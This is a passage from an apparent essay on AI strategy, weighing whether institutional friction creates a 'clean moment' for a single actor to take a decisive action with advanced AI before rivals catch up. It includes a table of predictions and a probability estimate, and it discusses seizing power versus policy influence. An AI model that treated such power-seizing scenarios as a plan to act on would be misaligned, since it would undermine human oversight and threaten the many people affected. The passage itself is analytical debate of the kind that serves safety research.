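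Christiano thinks the search for a single pivotal act is a mistake anyway. He would rather use AI to advance alignment research and demonstrate the risks convincingly, and he considers ordinary influence on policy more realistic than seizing power. Those approaches depend on other people's decisions, so slow institutions would delay them too.

Governments are the main exception, because they write many of the rules that bind companies. If anyone openly takes a decisive action in a high-friction world, it seems more likely to be a state with access to the best AI than a company. The rivals that matter would then be other states.

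### Which versions survive?

The continuity argument makes several predictions at once, and friction defeats only some of them. The table assumes that frictions hold until superintelligence arrives.

| Prediction about the time before superintelligence | If the frictions hold |
|---|---|
| World output will have doubled within four years | Fails |
| Most firms and armed forces will depend on AI | Fails, with exceptions such as software and targeting |
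| AI will already be guarding the systems an attacker would go for | Mostly fails |
| Governments and the public will be alarmed | Survives, and is already true of the American public |
| Governments will respond wisely | Doubtful, with or without friction |
| At least one rival will have comparable AI | Survives, unless progress jumps or a decisive action takes less time than the leader's head start |

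The last prediction limits what the friction reply can establish. A clean moment requires that no rival be close, so it can't be more likely than the absence of a close rival. Suppose friction is certain to keep power from spreading, the chance that governments fail to react in time is 50%, and the chance that no rival has comparable AI is 20%. If these are independent, the chance of a clean moment is 10%. Even if governments were certain to fail, the chance would be only 20%. Anyone who thinks it is higher has to argue for a sudden jump in ability, a hidden prototype or a very quick decisive action, and slow deployment is not evidence for any of these.
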